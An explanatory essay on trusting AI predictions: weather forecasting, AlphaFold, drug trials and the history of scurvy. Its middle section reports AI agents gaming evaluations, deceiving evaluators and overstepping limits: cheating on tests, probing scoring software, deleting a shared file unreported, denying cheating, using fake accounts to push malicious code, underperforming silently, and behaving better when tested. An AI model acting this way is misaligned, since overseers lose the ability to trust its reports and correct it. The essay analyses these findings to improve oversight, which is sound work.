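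Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their predictions were capped near the previous extreme. They also tended to make errors on the same events, so a forecaster who took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

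Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. They mainly argue that even a perfect model would underpredict record heat, and that its error would grow with the margin of the record. Developers trained these AI models to minimise the squared error of a single forecast, which makes the best forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is most likely to be 40 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the record is 41. The chance of a record is about 16 percent, but a perfect model forecasts 40. Across many such days, the model would be 1.5 degrees too low on average when the temperature broke the record. It would be 2.4 degrees too low when the temperature broke the record by at least 1 degree, and 3.3 degrees too low when it did so by at least 2.

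HRES produces a single simulation of the future, so it doesn't smooth out extremes in this way. Zhang and colleagues checked whether their choice of events had favoured HRES, and found the same ranking when they picked events for which both kinds of model had forecast a record. But they were still comparing an average with a single HRES run. It would be fairer to compare ensembles, which give a probability of a record. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have much the same trouble, since these learn from the same past weather.

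### What the AI ensembles did

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested this for heat in 2022. It compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It also included a version of the physics-based ensemble that was statistically corrected using its past errors, since weather services usually make similar corrections before publishing a forecast.

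They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance to a record that then occurs scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. The table shows the results for records. Its first and last columns cover forecasts three days ahead, and the middle column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

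| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble from 12 hours earlier, but the AI ensembles gave temperatures that high a substantial probability.

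These results depend partly on what the forecasts are compared with. Nobody measures the temperature in every cell, so researchers use a reconstruction. One reconstruction, ERA5, contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another, ECMWF's operational analysis, contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The AI ensembles had a large advantage over the physics-based ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, which their developers had used in training. Against ERA5, that advantage mostly disappeared, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble did better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles' Brier scores for records were again better, by 7 to 19 percent, although about half of the station records were still hotter than all their forecasts.

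Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one on heat, cold and wind, using thresholds from the old record to two standard deviations beyond it. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles' advantage on heat two days ahead grew from 18–34 percent at the old record to 55–62 percent at the highest threshold.

That is weak evidence against a cap, because only 28 readings in the whole year passed the highest threshold for heat. Much of the gain came from days without a record, when the physics-based ensemble had given extreme heat too much probability. When records did fall, WeatherNext 2 did slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble on one measure. The evidence for cold is better, because the AI ensembles also did better on the extreme events themselves. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model did worse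 throughout.

The October papers refute the claim that AI models can't forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature. They don't refute Sun and colleagues, because a local record may resemble weather elsewhere in a model's global training data. A day that breaks London's heat record would be ordinary in Seville, and a Pacific typhoon resembles an Atlantic hurricane. But the data contain no counterpart to a hurricane stronger than any on Earth since 1979. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a failure to extrapolate, and they suggest more experiments that remove extreme events from training.

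A hurricane forecast can also mix familiar and unfamiliar parts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, the model behind WeatherNext 2 placed the storm better than the physics-based ensemble about 90 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues had given a likely reason for this: large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and those winds aren't rare. But the model underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's forecasts can give up to an extra day of warning. That would help a town decide whether to evacuate, but the town also needs to know how strong the wind will be.

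### AlphaFold and its confidence scores

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Biologists had measured about 170,000 protein structures as of 2020, and AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million.

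Each predicted protein structure comes with a confidence score (pLDDT) for every amino acid. The score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the predicted surroundings of that amino acid would match a measured structure. A score above 90 counts as very high confidence. A score below 50 counts as very low and often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape. A second score estimates the error in the position of one part of the protein relative to another. Biologists need both scores because, when a flexible link joins two rigid halves of a protein, each half can score above 90 even though the predicted angle between them is very unreliable.

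In DeepMind's tests on newly measured proteins, the confidence scores matched the real accuracy well on average. But when Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data in 2023, they found that although most very confident parts fitted closely, some were clearly wrong. The same trained network produces both the prediction and the score, so a good match on familiar proteins is only weak evidence that the score will drop on an unfamiliar one. The forecasts in a weather ensemble can also agree and still be wrong, as when every forecast from the networks trained without strong hurricanes wrongly showed Hurricane Lee weakening.

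### Altered and unfamiliar binding sites

Chemists looking for drugs care most about the pocket in a protein where a small molecule binds. If they replaced the amino acids around K, the invented kidney drug, with ones that couldn't hold it, K should no longer fit into its enzyme. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues ran this kind of test on AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. One example was an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. They then tried phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. The models mostly kept placing ATP in or near the old pocket, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's.

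A model that had learned the forces between atoms should have moved the molecule once the enzyme lost its binding pocket. But the test is somewhat harsh, because the models were trained on a databank of molecules that did bind, so they had few examples of molecules that didn't. A natural enzyme also wouldn't lose its whole pocket at once. The result is most worrying for chemists who want to know whether a mutation will make a drug stop working, because a model has to account for this kind of change to predict that.

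Runs N' Poses, a collection that Peter Škrinjar and colleagues released the same year, tests more natural cases. It contains about 2,600 measured complexes of a protein and a small molecule, all published after the models' training cutoff. The researchers sorted the complexes by how closely each resembled something in the training data. The models did well on close matches and much worse on the least similar complexes, so an average over all 2,600 would mostly depend on how many familiar ones the collection contained. Both tests used models from 2024. Newer models may do better, but a chemist should still ask for their accuracy on the least familiar complexes.

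### Whether an untested prediction counts as knowledge

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the philosopher Zakharova argues that relying on predicted shapes that nobody has measured forces us to give up one of three plausible claims:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
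3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to get at it.

If the first two claims are true, AlphaFold's predictions must follow from a principle of protein folding that is part of scientific knowledge. Nobody knows that principle, so the third claim is false.

Zakharova defends the first claim by arguing that scientists use predicted shapes in the same way as measured ones, so calling the predictions something less than knowledge would make no practical difference. She adds that science has accepted untested predictions before, such as that of Neptune. For the second claim, she compares AlphaFold with a lottery. Someone who holds one of a million tickets knows the odds but doesn't know that her ticket will lose. Likewise, a biologist may know that AlphaFold is usually right without knowing that it is right about this protein. Zakharova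 rejects the third claim by drawing on Alexander Bird, who treats scientific knowledge as belonging to science as a whole. On his account, something can be known to science even if no particular person has it in mind, provided that it can be stated as a claim, science has ways of filtering out errors, and other people can use it in further work.

The weak point in Zakharova's argument is the assumption that AlphaFold has found a principle. She makes it only for the sake of argument, and leaves open whether the network relies on shortcuts instead. The binding tests make shortcuts more plausible, at least for small molecules. If AlphaFold does use them, then by her second claim its predictions aren't knowledge, even if every one is correct. Neptune is also an awkward example, because the same well-known theory led astronomers to predict the planet Vulcan, which doesn't exist.

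She considers a looser version of the second claim, under which a prediction may also count if a method that filters out errors produced it from enough data. She rejects this version because it adds nothing to the fact that AlphaFold is reliable. But for someone deciding whether to use a predicted shape, reliability on similar proteins is most of what matters. A lottery ticket holder may not know that she will lose, but she would be unwise to spend money as if she will win. A biologist can likewise ask how often AlphaFold is wrong about proteins like hers and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

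### Daily scores and missing scores

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. ECMWF tracks its forecasts' accuracy as a 12-month running average, so a general decline would soon show. Nobody tracks accuracy this way for most predicted proteins, and later experiments are a poor substitute because, as Zakharova notes, drug developers test the molecules they design and not the predicted protein shapes behind them. Suppose 10 percent of molecules work when the shape is right and 1 percent when it is wrong. Then about 9.6 percent of the molecules work if 95 percent of the shapes are right, and 8.2 percent work if only 80 percent are. Developers would need to test thousands of molecules to notice the difference, and each failure caused by a wrong shape would look like any other failed drug.

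Daily scores are much less informative about the rarest weather. Sun and colleagues found only 20 storms in six years that met their definition of Category 5. Even if a model had forecast all 20 well, its true failure rate on such storms could still be as high as 14 percent. Removing rare events from the training data and then testing the model on them is one of the few ways to learn more without waiting decades. Protein researchers could do the same by removing a whole family of proteins, retraining the model, and checking its predictions and confidence scores against the measured shapes.

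Biologists have a big advantage over weather forecasters because they usually have time to check a prediction before relying on it. A team about to spend years on a drug can measure the protein's shape first, and should do so if the binding pocket is unlike any in the training data.

AI ensembles have performed well enough for forecasters to rely on them for everyday weather and the paths of storms. For the strength of storms near or beyond the record, forecasters should also run a physics-based model, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. If the two disagree, forecasters shouldn't simply choose the model with the better average score. For example, if evacuating a town costs $50 million and failing to evacuate before a Category 5 hurricane costs $1 billion, evacuation is worthwhile when the chance of such a storm is above 5 percent. A physics-based forecast of a Category 5 hurricane may be enough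 to put the chance above 5 percent, even when every AI forecast is milder.

This safeguard could weaken if centres came to see the physics-based models as an unnecessary expense. Most AI models still need them for their starting analysis, but ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from observations, which ECMWF is bringing into real-time use. If such systems succeed, centres will have one less reason to keep the physics-based models and will have to decide whether better forecasts of a few extreme storms are worth the cost.

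## Whether an AI system's record can be taken at face value

ECMWF's forecasting network does the same calculation whether or not anyone will compare its forecast with the weather, so its daily scores are good evidence about the forecasts that people use. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or searching the web. It may behave differently when it is being tested, because the text it takes in about its situation may reveal that the task is a test.

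A machine can behave differently under test without having motives. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software fully controlled emissions only when it detected an official test. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If developers reward good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

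### What a test record can miss

Suppose an agent recognises 90 percent of tests and never cheats on those, but cheats on 20 percent of all other tasks. Testers will measure a cheating rate of 0.1 × 20%, or 2 percent, but the rate in real use will be 20 percent. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2 percent more precisely. Testers can deal with most distribution shifts by trying more varied cases, but this shift arises because the agent recognises when it is being tested.

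Whether an AI system's record can be taken at face value matters more when its results are hard to check. If an agent proposes K, the invented kidney drug, a clinical trial will show whether K works, however the agent behaved. But suppose K's manufacturer asks an agent to go through 40,000 patient records and report whether K damages the liver, and the agent reports no damage. It may have read every record, or only 500 and guessed. The manufacturer can't find out without repeating much of the work, so it has to rely on the agent's record on earlier tasks.

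*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, such as in AI safety research.

### How often agents cheat

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Its use of the word does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

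| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The individual figures are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance, so frequent cheating isn't inevitable. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability in its own tests, and thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal. Still, the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of the work scientists give to agents, so 0.8 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular research result came from cheating.

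Cheating also makes an agent look more capable than it is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. In the other passes, they cheated by such means as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the testing software's files. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more after such instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

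AISI's results suggest that asking an agent whether it cheated is not much use. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates between 7.8 and 14.1 percent for five models, with 475 runs each. These are probably underestimates, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often didn't mention it either.

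### Whether good behaviour carries over to real use

The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table are good news if the same models also behave well outside tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or just taught it to game the benchmarks that companies report.

Experts have already disagreed about whether to take an improvement in AI models' test records at face value. In 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and gave it access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.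 Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Test results would be the same under either explanation, though behaviour in use would be very different.

Even a company that knows its own model well can't easily settle the question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It listed as one limitation that models might recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*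 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR states that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions didn't change. METR's reason for agreeing matters most. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much damage, its good record offers little reassurance about a more capable successor.

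Volkswagen's case suggests that measuring behaviour in use is a partial remedy. A laboratory could let an agent finish 10,000 real tasks, then have people review everything it did on 200 of them picked at random. The agent couldn't single out the audited tasks for better behaviour, because they wouldn't be chosen until it had finished. It might behave better on every task if it expected an audit, which would be welcome as long as the audits continued. However, the audits would be expensive, and the auditors would need to be able to recognise cheating.

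Public data on real use are much weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, so they can't provide a rate of misbehavior to compare with the one in tests.

### When AI systems check each other

People can't check everything that agents produce, so they may use other AI systems to check it. Adding a second AI checker helps little if it misses mostly the same errors as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But if the second misses 80 percent of the errors that the first missed, together they miss 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker alone would miss 100, and adding the second would reduce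 that to 80 instead of 10.

Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help. Suppose no model can detect 8 percent of errors, because all the models learned the same mistake from the same textbooks. A thousand checkers would still miss those errors, and their unanimous approval would look like strong evidence.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even across companies and designs. A laboratory needs to know how often two models both miss an error,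 whether or not they agree on anything else. The study doesn't quite measure that, but its results are a good reason not to assume by default that models err independently.

AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. On a new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

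These agents were doing tasks, not reviewing them, so the figures may not apply to checkers. The figures are still a good reason to keep checkers from seeing each other's verdicts. They also matter when reading a track record, because 300 successes by agents that can see each other's work are much weaker evidence than 300 successes by agents working separately.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, propose using teams of deliberately diverse AI systems. They draw on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to get stuck in the same places, where someone with a different method can often make further progress. Singer and Garzino Demo see nothing in this argument that limits it to people.

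They are mainly concerned with discovery, but the case for diversity in checking is at least as good. Suppose the laboratory replaces its second checker with a worse one, which misses 30 percent of errors but independently of the first. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original pair. A laboratory should therefore choose a second checker by how many of the first one's misses it catches. It could estimate this by planting 1,000 known errors in its own papers, although real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

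It is difficult to get systems that are different enough. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that buying models from two companies won't solve this, and Singer and Garzino Demo accept that today's teams of agents fall short of what they have in mind. A statistical test or a laboratory experiment may be a better second check than another language model, because it goes wrong for different reasons.

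### Whether human scientists are any better

Human scientists also make mistakes together. For decades, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Singer and Garzino Demo recount how an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on that idea nearly stopped until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence for it in 1984. Scientists have interests too, such as careers that depend on publishing. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a project that replicated only 36 percent of a set of psychology studies. If people can rely on science despite these problems, it is fair to ask why AI should be held to a higher standard.

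Mo answers, much like Koskinen, that nobody can hold an agent accountable the way they can a scientist. An agent has no career to lose, and its explanation of what it did may not match what it did. This is mostly right, but it leaves out the people around the agent. A scientist who publishes an agent's results can still lose her job, and customers can abandon a company whose models cheat. Mo also wants a named person to be responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

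A stronger reason to treat AI differently is that every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of employing a dishonest analyst. About five will, and the other 95 can expose the false results by repeating the work. If all 100 instead use one model, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is dishonest in some subtle way, then probably no laboratory has a problem. But if one does, they all do, and repeating the work with the same model won't expose it.

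Mo proposes that software automatically record everything an agent does. She cites an evaluation of two AI systems that write research papers. The systems had faults, such as choosing the most favourable datasets, that readers could easily miss in the finished papers. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them. AISI's findings suggest that a record of the agent's actions will be more useful than its written reasoning.

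### Results that people can check without trusting the source

None of this matters for a result that people can fully check themselves. If an agent factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers, whether or not the agent is honest or has ever been right before. Mo makes the same point about the theorem on knots, whose proof made the network's opacity irrelevant. A clinical trial does much the same for K, provided that people who don't depend on the agent run it and analyse the data. The agent must also be unable to interfere with the check, since some models that AISI tested probed the software scoring them.

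The check has to cover the whole claim, which is much harder when the claim is that something doesn't exist. If an agent says it has found a compound that slows scarring, chemists can test that compound in a week. To check a claim that none of the 10,000 compounds in a library slows scarring, they would have to test them all. An agent that hadn't tried very hard would give the same answer as one that had searched thoroughly and found nothing. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse on some research without saying so. The chemists could add 20 compounds they already know work and see how many the agent finds, but this helps only if the agent can't tell which ones they added.

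## Whether treatments may be used before anyone knows how they work

A clinical trial can show that K, the hypothetical kidney drug, helps patients even if nobody trusts the AI system that proposed it. Doctors might still not know how K works. They have been in that position with many treatments and have usually used them anyway.

### Ether, lithium and aspirin

Before general anaesthesia, surgeons operated on conscious patients and worked as fast as they could, partly because they feared the shock might kill the patient. *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia* quotes an 1824 Lancet article's claim that every extra moment under the instruments "diminishes the chance of success". In 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, showed that a patient who breathed ether could sleep through an operation.

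The first influential theory of how anaesthetics work came half a century later, around 1900. Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton each found that anaesthetics are stronger the more easily they dissolve in fat, and concluded that they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984, as *Touch, light, wounding* recounts, Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same pattern in a firefly protein that contains no fat. Researchers now think that most anaesthetics act on proteins, including the GABA receptors that quieten nerve cells, but *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* notes that it isn't clear which targets matter most. *Windows to Consciousness* cites an estimate that more than 300 million patients a year have a general anaesthetic.

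Doctors could justify using ether because surgery without anesthesia was terrible and everyone present could see that ether worked. Its effect also wore off, and the person giving the ether could watch the patient and adjust the dose. Using anesthetics for minor operations was harder to justify. In 1848, 15-year-old Hannah Greener died within minutes of breathing chloroform to have a toenail removed.

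Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, argues that an anesthetized patient who doesn't respond, and later remembers nothing, may still have had some conscious experience. Ketamine in particular can leave a lot of brain activity going. Watching patients and asking them afterwards can't settle whether they experienced anything. To find out, researchers need to know more about how these drugs work.

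In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, and injected guinea pigs with urine from manic patients. He added lithium mainly to dissolve one of the ingredients. The animals became calm, possibly because the dose was making them ill, and Cade then tried lithium on patients. In 1949 he reported that several had improved dramatically. Controlled trials later confirmed that lithium works, and *Lithium and Therapeutic Targeting of GSK-3* describes it as a first-line treatment for bipolar disorder that also lowers the risk of suicide.

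Researchers have many theories about how lithium works. It inhibits an enzyme called GSK-3, for example, but that enzyme regulates so many processes that this explains little. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, review many other candidates, including effects on the immune system and the body's daily rhythms, and conclude that nobody has fully worked out the mechanism. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* proposes a test for such theories. If lithium worked mainly by blocking a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP, chemists should have been able to make better drugs that block it more precisely, but they haven't.

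Lithium is also dangerous. The effective dose is close to the toxic one, and one of Cade's first patients died of lithium poisoning. Doctors therefore regularly measure the level in patients' blood. They can often predict when lithium will do harm without knowing what it does in the brain, because they know how it leaves the body. The kidneys handle lithium much like sodium, so a patient who suddenly eats less salt may retain too much lithium. Ibuprofen can also raise the level.

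Aspirin was used the longest before anyone explained it. People had used willow bark, which contains a related substance, for centuries, and chemists at Bayer made a pure form of aspirin in 1897. Patients could feel that it relieved pain. In 1971 John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Later work showed that aspirin permanently disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, can't replace this enzyme, which explains why a small daily dose is enough to make clots less likely.

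Even this unusually good explanation did not lead doctors to expect aspirin's worst effect on children. Around 1980, researchers comparing sick children with healthier ones linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that follows infections such as flu.

### What a randomised trial can show

Suppose doctors choose 500 patients to get a drug, and kidney failure is less common among them than among 500 patients who don't get it. This may be because the doctors chose healthier people. In a randomised trial, a computer assigns each patient to the drug or a placebo by chance, so nothing about the patients can influence who gets the drug. The two groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought of. If they then fare differently, the cause must be the drug or luck, provided the trial treats and measures both groups in the same way.

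Statisticians can calculate how large a difference between two groups luck is likely to produce. If 150 of the 500 patients on the placebo have kidney failure within five years, and 100 of the 500 on K do, K appears to cut the risk from 30 to 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 5 to 15 percentage points, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. None of this reasoning requires knowing what K does inside a cell.

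The trial's result is an average, however. Suppose K cuts the risk from 30 to 15 percent in nine-tenths of patients, but raises it to 65 percent in the other tenth, who carry an unusual gene. The overall risk on K would then be 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20%, which is what the trial found. Unless the researchers recorded the gene, they couldn't know that K was harming 10 percent of patients. A biochemist who knew which enzyme K blocks might have thought to check for the gene.

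Researchers can look for such groups in the data, but they will find some by chance. In 1988 ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, found that a month of aspirin cut deaths from heart and circulatory disease from 11.8 to 9.4 percent. To illustrate this problem, the researchers also divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin seemed slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra. People dismiss this result because they can't imagine how a star sign could change the effect of aspirin. So even people who rely on trials use some knowledge of mechanisms when they decide which results to believe.

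A trial also doesn't show what happens at other doses, in combination with other drugs or in people it excluded. From 1957, for example, a German company sold thalidomide as a safe sedative, and many doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Nobody had tested it properly in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, although the mothers usually seemed fine.

More trials could fill any one of these gaps, but there are far too many combinations of age, dose, illness and other medicines to test them all. Understanding how a treatment works helps researchers choose which combinations to test.

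### How the navy lost its cure for scurvy

The history of scurvy shows what can go wrong when people change a treatment without knowing which part of it matters. Scurvy, which rots the gums and reopens old wounds, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. A lack of vitamin C causes the disease, but nobody at the time knew that vitamins existed.

*Scurvy* describes how James Lind, a surgeon on HMS Salisbury, took 12 sailors with scurvy in 1747 and gave each of six pairs a different treatment. One pair got oranges and lemons and recovered much faster than the rest, who got cider, vinegar, seawater, dilute sulphuric acid or a medicinal paste. The trial was tiny, but its result was right. In 1795, after further successes at sea, the Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice widely, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

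Many doctors thought the acid in citrus fruit cured scurvy. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter announced in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that he had cured the disease with crystals of citric acid, which he rated as highly as fresh fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so something else must have cured his patients, perhaps fresh food on shore. Lind's trial had already counted against the theory, since two other acids, vinegar and sulphuric acid, had failed to cure scurvy.

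If acid is what matters, any sour fruit should work. Navy doctors had long treated lemons and limes as much the same. In the 1780s, Gillespie asked for the preserved juice of "limes or lemons" in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, and he expected a captured cargo of lime juice to keep for several years. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which British colonies could supply. Limes are more acidic, so the change may have looked like an improvement.

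Replacing lemon juice with lime juice was a disaster that took a long time to show. Experiments on animals in 1918 found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice had almost no effect. Heat, air and contact with copper all destroy vitamin C. About 10 milligrams a day prevents scurvy. An ounce of fresh lemon juice contains roughly that much, so an ounce of juice a quarter as strong would supply less than 3 milligrams.

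Few people noticed that the lime juice did almost nothing to prevent scurvy, because steamships had made voyages shorter. Scurvy takes a couple of months to develop, and most crews now reached fresh food before then, so the juice seemed to work. Polar expeditions were among the few real tests left. In 1875 and 1876, scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition whose ships had served lime juice every day.

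Doctors then had to explain why the cure had failed. Some already attributed scurvy to other causes. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859) credits dry decks, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness, among other measures, with keeping one Arctic crew free of the disease for a long time. By the end of the century, a newer theory was that scurvy came from bacterial poisons in badly tinned meat. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) calls the belief in vegetables and lime juice "an article of medical faith".

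The tinned-meat theory made things worse, because anyone who believed it would inspect the tins and stop worrying about fruit. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* describes how much attention the planners of Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901 to 1904 gave to scurvy. The expedition's doctor accepted the theory, but the men still got scurvy. They recovered when they ate fresh seal meat, which contains some vitamin C. This also fitted the theory, since the seal meat wasn't tinned. In 1907 two Norwegian scientists, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that guinea pigs could get scurvy, which gave researchers a quick way to test foods. Chemists identified vitamin C in the early 1930s.

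People who think science needs understanding can fairly cite this case, because the navy would have kept the lemons if it had known about vitamin C. But it could have found out that limes were worse without knowing that, by giving lemon juice to half of the sailors on a long voyage and lime juice to the other half. Sailors would also have been safer with no theory than with the acid theory, because someone who has no idea why lemons work has no reason to think that limes will. The navy's mistake was to rely on the lemons' record after it had switched to limes.

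A manufacturer could make the same mistake with K. If a cheaper process removes an impurity that caused part of the drug's effect, the old trial no longer applies.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, one of the most advanced drugs developed with AI, is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the disease without reversing it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target, an enzyme called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. The company tested the drug on animals and then for safety on 78 healthy people.

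Rentosertib's mechanism is clearer than lithium's. Its target, the enzyme TNIK, helps to activate the cells that make scar tissue, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the AI system designed molecules to fit a particular pocket in TNIK. So rentosertib resembles the version of K in which biochemists know what the drug does, even if it is hard to say why the AI ranked that target first. But a plausible mechanism is not enough to show that the drug works, since drugs aimed at other promising targets for this disease have failed in patients.

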